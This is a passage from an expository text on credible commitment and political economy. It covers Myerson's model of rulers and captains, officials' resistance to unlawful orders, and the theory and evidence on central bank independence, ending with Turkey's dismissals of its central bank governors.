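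James then turned against his own side. In 1687 he suspended the laws that penalised Catholics and Protestant dissenters, which alarmed the Tories, who were committed to the Church of England. He gave Catholics military and civil posts that the law denied them, and he expelled the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, whose fellowships counted as property. He also tried to fill Parliament with a new coalition of Catholics and radical dissenters. According to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, the Tories feared for the Church and the Whigs for the independence of Parliament, and by 1688 both agreed they had to unite.

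In the example, if the ruler takes 4 from both groups, each gets 6 by submitting, 5 by resisting alone and 9 if both resist. A group should therefore resist if it thinks the other is at least 25% likely to resist. This is true even if neither group is generous or thinks about future years.

Many landowners held estates that Henry VIII had confiscated from monasteries, and they worried that a Catholic king would return the land to the Church. To reassure them, James commissioned and closely supervised a book explaining that their titles were legally secure, but it gave them no way to stop him if he changed his mind. Koyama takes the need for such a book as a sign of how little confidence remained.

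In June 1688 James's wife gave birth to a son. Until then Protestants could wait for his Protestant daughter Mary to inherit the throne, but now they faced a line of Catholic kings. Later that month seven leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. James had enlarged his army from about 9,000 men to more than 30,000, but after William landed, the commander John Churchill, James's other daughter, Anne, and other leading figures deserted him. James fled on 23 December.

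Koyama traced the careers of 66 Tories who sat both in the Parliament of 1685 and in at least one of the Parliaments that had debated James's right to the throne. Twenty-two actively supported the Revolution, 18 opposed it, and the positions of the other 26 are not recorded. Of the 36 Whigs who met the same criteria, only one opposed it. The split among the Tories was enough to deprive James of the united support he had relied on in 1685.

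The Revolution of 1688 only partly tests Weingast's theory. William brought a Dutch army, so the English didn't have to defeat James by themselves. They also united without a written list of what a king could not do, since the Bill of Rights came afterwards. On Weingast's theory, the Bill would have made it easier to unite against a later king by giving both parties the same list of forbidden acts. Murrell found that the Bill mostly restated existing rules, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because even a restatement can show each party what the other has publicly accepted. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) discusses how constitutions often form out of crises, which are also times when groups can see that they need each other.

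### Captains who might not get paid

Even an absolute ruler needed supporters to win power, so he had to make them one promise they believed. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studies how he can make such a promise believable when he will be tempted to cheat his supporters after they have won.

Myerson imagines an island that yields a steady revenue to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to help him fight them. A leader with *n* captains who faces a rival with *m* wins with probability

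*p* = *n*^*s* / (*n*^*s* + *m*^*s*).

In Myerson's main example, *s* is 1.5, so a leader with 30 captains beats a rival with 20 about 65% of the time. Taking the year as the unit of time, the island yields 90 a year, and a challenger arrives once every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. Everyone discounts the future at 5% a year, a discount factor of about 0.95.

A captain fights only if his expected reward is at least the 5 that fighting costs him. An income of *y* a year until the next challenge is worth *y*/(0.05 + 0.2), or 4*y*, and he receives it only if his side wins, so *p* × 4*y* must be at least 5. When both sides have 30 captains, *p* is one half, so each captain must get 2.5 a year. The leader pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15.

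Whether the captains can believe he will go on paying depends on what happens if he stops. Myerson compares three arrangements:

| Leader | If he cheats a captain | He can recruit only against rivals with at most |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain leaves, and the others don't find out | 12.03 captains |
| With a weak court | All the captains find out and refuse to fight in the next battle | 16.13 captains |
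| With a strong court | The court removes him at once | about 38 captains |

(Myerson allows fractions of a captain to keep the mathematics simple.)

A leader who keeps his promises to 30 captains has 15 a year left for himself. He discounts this income at 5% a year and has a 10% yearly risk of losing power, since one challenger comes every five years and wins half the time. His position is worth 15/0.15, or 100. If he cheats everyone under a weak court, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 90/0.25, or 360. He would therefore cheat, and the captains foresee this and never join him. Under a strong court, cheating is worth nothing because he falls immediately, so he pays them.

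An absolute leader is also tempted to cheat a few captains at a time, because those who remain don't know that their side has become weaker and will fight for the same pay.

Thirty captains is also the equilibrium number in this competition. If every rival has 30, a new leader does best by recruiting 30 and promising them 83% of the revenue. Against rivals of that size, neither an absolute leader nor one with a weak court can recruit anybody.

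This gives an ambitious leader a reason to make himself removable. Before the battle, a leader with a strong court has an even chance of a position worth 100, so he expects 50, while one with a weak court has no captains and expects nothing. After he wins, he would rather have the 360, much as the ruler in the loan example would rather default once he has the money. Like weak autocrats who share power, he accepts the limit while he still needs help.

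### When challengers are rare

The difference between the two courts grows as the ruler becomes more secure. Write *R* for his revenue, *W* for the captains' total pay, δ for the discount rate and λ for the rate at which challengers arrive. A leader with a weak court pays only if

(*R* − *W*) / (δ + λ − λ*p*) ≥ *R* / (δ + λ), which simplifies to *W*/*R* ≤ *p* × λ/(δ + λ).

The last fraction is the present value of one unit received when the next challenger arrives. In the example it is 0.8, so against an equal force (*p* = 0.5) the leader will give up at most 40% of his revenue. If a challenger comes only once in a thousand years, the fraction drops to about 0.02 and the maximum to about 1%.

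With the other numbers unchanged, Myerson's formulas give these results:

| Average time between challenges | Largest rival force a weak court can face | Captains in the strong-court equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16 | 30 |
| 20 years | 25 | 72 |
| 100 years | 14 | 115 |
| 1,000 years | 2 | 133 |

As challenges become rarer, the weak court gains strength at first because captains accept lower pay when they fight less often. When challenges become rarer still, the next battle is so far away that the leader hardly minds losing it. The strong court keeps growing, and its captains receive about 75% of the revenue even when challenges come once in a thousand years. A ruler with almost no rivals therefore has little reason to fear losing his supporters' help, and in this model only their power to depose him makes him keep his word.

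Myerson assumes that a strong court has this power. He reasons that once everyone at court knows the ruler has no support, someone will probably challenge him immediately. That is easy to believe if any of the captains could lead the challenge, but much harder to believe if nobody on the island could hope to beat the ruler.

Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* explains a ruler's everyday power in a way that makes sudden falls more plausible. It builds on Schelling's idea of a focal point, something that leads people to expect the same one of several possible outcomes. Suppose two peasants reach the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the first gains, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. A recognised ruler can settle this by naming one of them. Each peasant then does best by obeying because he expects the other to obey, so no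 soldier needs to be there. The ruler can charge for this, which is where his revenue comes from. A ruler whose power depends on being the focal point can lose it quickly once people expect others to obey someone else. One whose power comes from weapons he operates himself is much harder to remove this way.

A court that can depose the leader could also demand more than he promised. In Myerson's example, if the captains insist on equal shares of everything, there end up being 18 of them, and each receives 5 a year instead of 2.5. They keep their number small because each new member reduces everyone's share. With so few captains, they would beat a leader who has 30 only about a third of the time.

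Medieval England had something close to a strong court. Koyama explains that feudal custom allowed a lord to formally withdraw his loyalty from the king without committing treason, and the Crown executed no English earl for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306. Rebels usually wanted to make the king honour his obligations and could later return to favour. Koyama, Desiree Desierto and Jacob Hall studied the barons who rebelled against King John before he granted Magna Carta in 1215. A baron was more likely to join if rebels in his family network held more castles. This fits the idea that barons waited for enough strong allies, although relatives may also have shared grievances.

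The barons later lost much of this power. Artillery made their castles obsolete, and they found it harder to keep private armies. By the time of the Stuarts, Parliament's control of taxes was a more practical check on the king than a baron's castle.

Myerson's court also protects only the people its members care about. A leader can rob a foreigner or an unpopular minority without losing his captains' trust if they don't expect him to treat them the same way. A lender outside the court therefore needs the captains to see a default on her loan as a warning to themselves. Myerson thinks a written constitution can gain force in the same way. If a leader has always promised his supporters that he will obey it, they may doubt his other promises once he breaks it.

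### Officials who may not carry out the order

A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders between battles. Spinoza thought that officials could refuse an unlawful command, but he gave little reason why they would. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that an official who tortures prisoners or shoots protesters may face punishment after the ruler falls, so he has a reason to put less effort into unlawful orders than into lawful ones.

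How much less he does depends on what his colleagues do. If they all work hard at repression, the ruler will probably survive and nobody will be punished. If they all hold back, the ruler will probably fall, and anyone who worked hard will be in danger.

In a numerical example by Dragu and Polborn, officials put an effort of 2 into a lawful order. An unlawful order has two stable outcomes: either every official puts in 1.876 and faces about a 3% chance of being held accountable later, or every official puts in 0.592 and faces about an 84% chance. The ruler's payoff is the officials' effort minus the distance between the policy he chooses and the one he wants. Suppose he wants a policy of 3 and the law allows nothing above 1.8. If he obeys the law, his payoff is 2 − 1.2, or 0.8. If he breaks it to get the policy he wants, his payoff is 1.876 when officials work hard and 0.592 when they hold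 back. So he obeys the law only if he expects them to hold back.

Fear of punishment alone has little effect in this example. The ruler will give up at most 0.124 of policy distance to stay within the law when officials expect one another to work hard, compared with 1.408 when they expect one another to hold back. Dragu and Polborn conclude that coordination can matter more than the punishments themselves, although without some risk of punishment the officials would have nothing to coordinate about. They chose the numbers to show that this is possible, so the example doesn't measure how large the effect is in real governments.

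Written law can help officials as Weingast's public line helps citizens, because each official can use it to predict which orders the others are likely to resist. It works less well if officials overlook small breaches. Suppose they work hard on any policy up to 2 and hold back only beyond that. The ruler then chooses 2, slightly over the legal limit of 1.8, and gets 0.876 instead of the 0.8 he would get by obeying the law.

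Dragu and Polborn illustrate this with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force against the protesters, and the rulers lost power. In Bahrain and Syria, soldiers were willing to use force, and the rulers stayed in power. These four cases show how much depended on the soldiers, though not why they behaved differently. The risk that soldiers will refuse to use force would not restrain a ruler with no human staff.

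Punishment can also come slowly. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, but courts in Chile and Argentina did not begin convicting hundreds of officials until more than 20 years after military rule ended. An official with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would give a punishment 20 years away only about 12% of the weight of an immediate one.

### Why the threat may fail

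All three models allow outcomes in which nobody resists. In Weingast's game, two groups that expect no help from each other will both submit, however clear the line is. In Myerson's example, even a leader with a strong court can't recruit against a rival with 30 captains unless people expect the leader to have more than about six captains himself. With fewer, he would be so likely to lose that his captains would demand more than the island's whole revenue. The models show which limits could hold if people expect them to, but can't predict whether people will expect it. A lender has to judge that from a country's history, and may be wrong.

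A ruler can also try to stop his supporters from acting together. Myerson admits that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised their own courts by spreading suspicion, so nobody dared to organise against them. He treats such tyrants as exceptions, because people who had foreseen the terror would not have helped them to power. He adds that the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges after Stalin's death, which is closer to what his model predicts.

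This explains why supporters should be careful whom they help, but it is no use to those who have already chosen badly. It also assumes that a regime will eventually face a challenge in which it needs willing helpers, and a tyrant who expects no such challenge can rely on fear for as long as he lives.

Purges are hard to resist because they often begin with a single victim. The ruler accuses one captain of treason, and the others have to decide whether he is punishing a traitor or cheating a loyal man. Those who speak up early may be accused next. Myerson's court also needs some control over who joins it, because a leader who can freely replace his captains has no reason to pay the old ones. Anne similarly weakened the Whigs in the Lords by creating twelve new peers to outvote them, although the Whigs kept their seats and were not executed.

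Supporters may also not mind when their leader breaks the rules. Myerson warns that a democratic constitution is in danger if the holder of its most powerful office can openly violate it and still keep his active supporters' trust. He thinks this is more likely in a new democracy, where leaders may have built their following through private violence or stolen public money. Supporters who joined such a leader on those terms have little reason to desert him if he carries on in the same way after swearing to uphold the constitution.

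## Handing a decision to an independent central bank

A ruler who expects to be tempted when making a decision can give that decision to a body with its own aims and some protection from being dismissed or overruled. This is called *delegation*. Economists have studied it most closely in central banks, which influence inflation by controlling a country's money supply and short-term interest rates.

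### The temptation to surprise people

Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and produce more. If they expected the higher inflation, wages already allow for it and output stays the same.

Kydland and Prescott used this example to show why a government's promise of stable prices is hard to believe. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned it into an explanation of why inflation was so high. In a simple version, the government tries to minimise the loss

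*L* = *p*² + *b*(*p* − *e* − *k*)²,

where *p* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expected, both in percent. Output rises above its normal level by *p* − *e*, and *k* is the rise the government wants. The number *b* is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation.

Barro and Gordon assume that the government shares the public's preferences. It wants extra output because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole.

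It chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. Taking *e* as fixed, it does best with

*p* = *b*(*e* + *k*)/(1 + *b*).

People can work this out too, so they expect the inflation rate the government will choose. Setting *e* equal to *p* gives *p* = *bk*. With *b* at 0.5 and *k* at 4, inflation is 2%. Output doesn't rise, because the inflation surprises nobody, and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4², or 12. If the government could promise zero inflation, be believed and keep its word, the loss would be 8.

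But once people expected zero inflation, the government would choose 1.33% and cut its loss to 5.33. People foresee this, so they don't expect zero.

Barro and Gordon (1983) point out in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that a government in debt has another reason to create surprise inflation, which reduces the real value of what it owes. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation would have saved it about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion it earned that year by creating money. A modern government can get this benefit while still paying its lenders in full, whereas a Stuart king had to stop paying his to get a similar one.

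### Reputation and fixed rules

Barro and Gordon then ask whether fear of losing its reputation could make a government keep its promise. Suppose that after surprise inflation, people expect 2% inflation for one year before trusting the government again. In the example, breaking the promise lowers the government's loss by 2.67 this year but raises it by 4 next year, from 8 to 12. The government therefore keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least two thirds.

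Their own model is less encouraging. In it, the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to the size of the surprise, and the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation exactly equals the next year's loss, so a government that discounts the future at all will break that promise. It can keep a promise of somewhat higher inflation, and the more patient it is, the lower that rate can be.

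In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff calls this kind of reputation fragile. It depends on people sharing the same beliefs about when to trust the government and how long to punish it, and they might never trust it.

Kydland and Prescott preferred a simple rule, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke it. They suggested that changes to the rule might take effect only after two years. The delay would remove most of the temptation, because people could renegotiate their wages before a change took effect. They saw a similar reason for a majority to limit itself by constitution. If workers gave up the power to seize capitalists' wealth, capitalists would save and invest more, which would raise wages.

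Rogoff objects that nobody can write a rule for every shock. A government might sensibly suspend a price rule in wartime, but then the law has to define a war and specify what happens to the money supply afterwards. A vague exemption invites abuse, while a long list of exact ones makes it hard for the public to check whether the government is obeying the rule. A person with some judgment can deal with surprises that the people who wrote the rule never imagined.

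### A banker who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. If the banker's *b* is 0.1, the same formula gives inflation of 0.1 × 4, or 0.4%. Society still judges the result with its own *b* of 0.5, so its loss is 0.4² + 8, or 8.16, which is almost as good as the loss of 8 under a kept promise of zero inflation.

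Once people expect 0.4% inflation, the banker wants 0.4% too, so nobody has to trust him to resist temptation. They do need to know what sort of person he is, and Rogoff thinks they can get some idea from his career, his past statements and whether his friends are other bankers. Politicians will sincerely complain that his interest rates are too high, because they would like more inflation once wages are set. But they will reappoint him to keep next year's inflation expectations low.

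The drawback is that he responds too weakly to shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3. A government with a *b* of 0.5 would let inflation rise by one point, so output would fall by only 2. The banker lets inflation rise by only 0.27 points, and output falls by 2.73. If shocks vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3, society's average losses are:

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
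|---|---|---|---|
| Government (*b* = 0.5) | 2% | 12 | 15.0 |
| Conservative banker (*b* = 0.1) | 0.4% | 8.16 | 11.95 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (*b* = 0) | 0% | 8 | 12.5 |
| Government that keeps a promise of zero on average but responds to shocks | 0% | 8 | 11.0 |

The banker who cares only about inflation does worse than the moderately conservative one because he ignores the shocks. In this example, the best value of *b* is about 0.14. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Independence is worth more when the temptation to inflate is stronger. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) finds that the best degree of independence rises with the natural rate of unemployment and the benefits of surprise inflation.

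### Keeping the ability to respond

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed how to reach the last row of the table. In his model, the government appoints a banker with ordinary preferences and cuts his reward by a fixed fine for each point of inflation. In the example, the right fine is 4 per point, in the same units as the loss. When people expect zero inflation, a little extra inflation reduces the banker's loss by 4 per point, so the fine exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. Because the fine per point is constant, he still responds to an oil shock as society would want.

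A low inflation target can have the same effect, as Lars Svensson shows in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The target should equal the rate society wants minus the bias, here −2%. The bank then minimises (*p* + 2)² instead of *p*². This expands to *p*² + 4*p* + 4, where *p*² is the ordinary loss from inflation, 4*p* is Walsh's fine, and the constant 4 doesn't affect what the bank chooses. So a bank with a target of −2% delivers 0% inflation. But it would miss its target every year, which might make it look incompetent.

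Few governments have tied a central banker's reward to inflation. New Zealand came closest, with a public agreement that set out the bank's goal and the penalties for missing it.

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 proposal keeps Rogoff's conservative banker but lets the government overrule him at a loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 5. In an ordinary year, the government would gain less than 5 from higher inflation, so it leaves the banker alone. If a shock cuts output by more than about 3.1, the government would gain more than 5, so the banker raises inflation just enough that overruling him isn't worthwhile. This example ignores a small rise in expected inflation, which occurs because people know he will sometimes give way. The banker is therefore strict except when shocks are severe, and the government may never have to overrule him.

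### Taking the power back

All these arrangements depend on the government being unable to cancel them easily. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objects that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the temptation to create surprise inflation, because the government is now tempted to change the contract. As in Hobbes's argument, the government can undo the bank's independence because it granted it.

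In the example, once people expect 0.4% inflation, the government can overrule the conservative banker, set inflation at 1.47% and cut its loss from 8.16 to about 6.45. The penalty for doing so must therefore exceed about 1.7 to deter it. The government gains even more by breaking Walsh's contract. If it cancels the fine once people expect zero inflation, its loss falls from 8 to 5.33, a gain of 2.67.

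A smaller penalty for overruling the banker still lowers inflation. If the penalty were only 1, the banker could keep control by letting inflation rise to about 0.78%, well below the 2% the government would produce by itself.

However, a cost above 1.7 may not prevent an override if people expect high inflation. If an override costs 2.5 and people expect the government to use it and produce 2% inflation, they build 2% into their wages. If the banker then stays in charge, he will hold inflation to about 0.55%, and output will fall below normal. Avoiding that slump makes an override worth about 3.2 to the government, so it overrides him, as people expected. Under the same law, the same politicians would have left the bank alone if people had expected 0.4% inflation. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) warns of a related problem with clauses that let governments change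 a fixed exchange rate in a crisis. These clauses can improve welfare in principle, but governments with limited credibility have trouble making them work.

McCallum also argued that a central bank does not always need a binding commitment. He thought it could choose low average inflation without one and still respond to booms and slumps. That is possible, since a central bank can understand the problem as well as any economist. But people setting wages would still need a reason to expect the bank to avoid surprise inflation even when it would help.

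Rogoff had already considered that an independent bank might be a "mere veil" and that the government would overrule it as soon as the two really disagreed. He took this seriously but thought it wasn't the whole truth, because legislatures are slow. Surprise inflation works only if it comes before people can renegotiate their wages. If most wage agreements last a year and repealing the bank's independence takes 18 months of hearings and votes, people will have adjusted before the government gets control. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini gave McCallum much the same answer. They argued that the government has to be deterred from changing the institution only for as long as existing contracts last, and that the loss of reputation could be part of the deterrent. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, describe how political institutions can slow such a change,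 reduce the gain from it or prevent it.

### Costs of changing the banker's terms

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put these costs into the model and reached a discouraging result. His government announces a fine for inflation, people form their expectations, and the government may then change the fine. This is what he calls reappointment, and its cost grows with the square of the change. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation: Do We Really Need Prohibitive Reappointment Costs?*, restates the formulas. If *c* is the weight of these costs, inflation in a single round is

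*p* = *bk* / (1 + *c*(1 + *b*)²).

Inflation is lower when reducing the fine costs the government more, but it never falls to zero. The first small reduction costs almost nothing, so the government always makes one.

If the game repeats every year, the government might keep a promise of zero inflation to protect its reputation. Jensen assumes that a broken promise leads to one year of the single-round result. The government then needs a discount factor of at least

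(1 + *c*(1 + *b*)²) / ((1 + *b*)(1 + *c*(1 + *b*))).

With the usual numbers, the two formulas give:

| Weight of reappointment costs (*c*) | Inflation in a single round | Discount factor needed for zero inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.94% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.62% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.95 |

So delegation helps a government that would otherwise have no credibility, but makes it harder for a fairly patient one to reach zero inflation. When *c* is 1, the government's gain from breaking its promise falls from 2.67 to 1.07. Reappointment costs also hold inflation down in the year of mistrust that follows, so the government's loss from that year falls from 4 to 1.23, a larger proportional drop.

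Much of this depends on small changes being easy to make. That fits quiet pressure on officials, or replacing one board member with someone slightly more lenient. It fits a change in the law less well, because even a small change needs a majority in the legislature. If cancelling Walsh's fine had a fixed cost above 2.67, the government would leave it in place as long as people expected zero.

Rotondi also argues that Jensen leaves out the banker's own reputation. A banker who wants people to trust his inflation target has a reason to meet it whatever the government does. He finds that with such a banker, reappointment costs can secure the best policy if they are fairly high but not prohibitive. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* likewise finds that suitable contracts can produce zero inflation in economies with low discount factors, where a government acting alone could not.

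According to two papers that Rotondi discusses, moving the temptation from monetary policy to the banker's contract helps if the public can observe changes to the contract more easily than it can observe the policy itself. Jensen replies that the benefit then comes from transparency, and delegation adds nothing. Rotondi credits Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff with pointing out another risk, that a government might secretly compensate the banker for his fines. The banker would then be much like the man who took the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, since each would accept payment to release someone else from a commitment.

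### Which laws restrain whom

A statute creates costs of this kind by taking particular methods of control away from particular people. The usual provisions are:

| Provision | Whom it restrains | How they might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, overlapping terms of office | A new government that wants its own people on the board | Waiting for vacancies or pressing members to resign |
| Dismissal only for cause | The president or minister | Alleging misconduct |
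| The bank's own budget | Whoever approves public spending, usually the legislature | Changing the law on what the bank may keep |
| Ban on lending to the government | The finance ministry and an obliging central banker | Having the bank buy government bonds from private investors |
| Published inflation target | The central bank, and a government that wants to change its goal quietly | Setting a vague target or openly changing it |

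Long terms also make central bankers more patient, according to Rogoff, because they expect to still be in office when people react to their decisions. Overlapping terms slow a new government's efforts to take control of the board. If one seat on a board of seven falls vacant every two years, the government needs at least six years to appoint a majority, unless members leave early. If all the terms ended together, it could replace the whole board after one election.

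Fixed terms of office mean little if a president can dismiss officials early. Protection from dismissal depends on the courts, which decide whether the alleged cause for dismissal is real. In September 2025 all three living former chairs of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, joined a brief to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook*. According to *Central Bank Independence: Lessons from Maastricht*, the former chairs argued that the president could not remove the bank's governors at will, and warned that losing this protection might raise inflation expectations and US borrowing costs.

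A central banker whose job is secure can still run out of money to pay his staff. Central banks usually earn interest on the bonds they hold, and if the law lets them pay their expenses from it, the legislature loses a yearly chance to punish them by cutting their budget. This makes them more independent but also less accountable, so such laws often require them to publish their accounts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists a bank's ability to refuse to finance budget deficits among the main aspects of independence. A legal ban on lending to the government makes refusing easier, since the banker can tell the finance minister that lending would be illegal. In 1694, the English Parliament similarly barred the Bank of England from lending to the Crown without Parliament's approval. But modern bans are easy to evade, because private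 banks can safely lend to the government if the central bank stands ready to buy the government bonds from them. According to the Levy Institute's *Central Bank Independence*, US law has contained a ban since the Federal Reserve was founded in 1913, but it did little to hinder deficit financing in the Second World War, when deficits reached a quarter of national income.

Wood (2006) argues that a central bank is independent only when the government doesn't depend on it for money. A minister who can pay for a war from taxes and ordinary loans has little reason to attack a ban on borrowing from the central bank, but one who can't will look for a way around it.

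Unlike the other provisions, a published target also restrains the banker, whose protection would otherwise let him do as he liked. If the target is a single number, the public can see when he misses it, though not whether he was careless or unlucky. The target also exposes a government that pressures him. If the law sets it at 2% and the minister wants 4%, the minister has to change it publicly, and people can then allow for the higher inflation when they negotiate wages.

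All five provisions are usually ordinary laws, so they restrain a president or minister much better than they restrain a legislature. A party that controls both the executive and the legislature can repeal them. *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* therefore argues that central bank independence should work better in countries with several veto players. Rogoff adds that those players must want different things, because a unanimous legislature could repeal the provisions quickly. Surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so creditors' representatives have a reason to use hearings and votes to delay repeal.

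## How well central bank independence has worked and held

If delegation works as the models predict, countries whose laws protect the central bank should have lower inflation. Economists needed a measure of protection before they could test this. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, graded the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features. Each grade ran from 0 to 1, and they combined the grades with these weights:

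| What the law covers | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, term and dismissal | 20% |
| Who decides monetary policy | 15% |
| The bank's objectives | 15% |
| Limits on lending to the government | 50% |

Dismissal is one of four items in the first row, so it makes up only 5% of the score. If a government gave itself the power to fire the governor at will, the score would fall by at most 0.05. A lending ban could still make the bank look independent, even though a more obliging governor would help the government evade the ban.

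The three economists therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, so its governors lasted about 13 months. The economists suspected that a bank was dependent if its governor changed more than once every four or five years, because governors would then tend to leave with the governments that chose them.

In industrial countries, stronger legal protection for the central bank went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but faster turnover of central bank governors went with higher inflation, which suggests that the laws there were a poor guide to how independent the banks were in practice. Turnover is a rough measure too, since an obedient governor can keep his job for decades, and a government may fire a governor because inflation is already high.

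### Is independence the cause?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3% inflation. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent ones and averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear link with unemployment, average growth or how much growth varied. The result on growth's variability is surprising because, in Rogoff's model, a conservative central banker lets output vary more.

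With only 16 countries, it is hard to rule out other explanations. Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, argued that the financial sector's opposition to inflation causes both central bank independence and low inflation. Banks and other lenders lose from inflation, so where they have political influence they push for an independent central bank and defend its unpopular decisions. Posen scored countries on features he expected to make this opposition effective, such as a federal constitution and banks that could do every kind of financial business. Once he allowed for these scores, independence no longer helped predict inflation.

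The features Posen uses are indirect signs of what lenders wanted, and lenders may need an independent central bank to get it. But his argument fits Stasavage's finding that in England the government's creditors were safest while their Whig allies held power.

Posen later tested credibility more directly. If people believe that a central bank will bring inflation down, they should moderate their wage demands early, and the bank should be able to succeed with a shallower slump. *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) found no such benefit in 17 rich countries. For a given reduction in inflation, countries with independent banks lost at least as much output as the others. An independent bank may therefore deliver low inflation because it is willing to cause a slump, even if people don't believe its promises in advance.

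Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, used a larger sample of 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. They found that legal independence explained very little of the difference in inflation between countries after controlling for openness to trade, political instability, government debt and earlier inflation. Controlling for earlier inflation may hide some of the effect of independence, because an independent bank could have kept that inflation low too.

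Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, suggested why the average effect might be small. Politicians can ignore a new central bank law if nothing restrains them, and the law changes little where strong institutions already do. The effect should therefore be largest in countries between these extremes, and their comparison of inflation before and after reforms supported this. They also found signs that politicians who lost control of the money supply turned to other tools, such as higher public spending.

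Newer data sets cover many more reforms. For *Central Bank Independence in the World*, Garriga (2016) coded the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) used these data to study 118 developing countries in *More Effective than We Thought*, and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in more democratic countries. The earlier study may have found no such link because it covered years before most developing countries had passed strong laws.

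Reforms don't happen at random, however. Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, found that countries were more likely to strengthen central bank independence in law if they had taken a loan from the International Monetary Fund or joined a currency union. A country that borrows from the Fund is often in crisis, and its inflation might have fallen afterwards even without the reform.

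Other economists have measured the political pressure that legal indices miss. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards for signs of it. Politicians who applied pressure nearly always wanted lower interest rates, and strong legal protection did not reliably stop them. Inflation tended to be higher afterwards.

Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contacts are harmless, so he identified pressure using President Richard Nixon's campaign to make the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, ease policy before the 1972 election. Nixon pressured Burns without changing the law or dismissing anyone. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six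 months, raises prices by roughly 7% or 8% over a decade and brings no lasting gain in output. This is close to what the surprise-inflation model predicts, though the estimate depends heavily on one president.

### Turkey's governors

Turkey passed a strong central bank law in 2001, after a financial crisis. It made price stability the bank's main goal, banned lending to the treasury and gave the governor a five-year term. Inflation, which had often exceeded 60% in the 1990s, fell below 10% within a few years of the law.

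In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, a decree removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law and gave the president the power to appoint the governor. The bank's goal and the lending ban stayed in place. A year later President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, saying Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut interest rates. The new governor cut the main rate from 24% to 19.75% within three weeks.

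Erdoğan dismissed that successor in November 2020. His replacement, Naci Ağbal, raised rates and lasted a little over four months. Erdoğan removed him in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%, and the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened. Under the next governor, the bank cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year even though inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

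Five governors of Turkey's central bank left between July 2019 and February 2024, about one a year, which is close to the old Argentine rate. Losing protection against dismissal would lower Turkey's score on the 1992 scale by only a few hundredths of a point. But it was the governor who would have had to refuse the president, so the rest of the law did little to protect the bank's independence once the president could dismiss the governor by decree.

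Erdoğan reversed course after his re-election in 2023 by appointing different officials, and Turkey's central bank had raised its rate to 50% by March 2024. Because the change depended on his appointments, lenders still had to judge how long he would tolerate the new officials.

### Argentina's currency board

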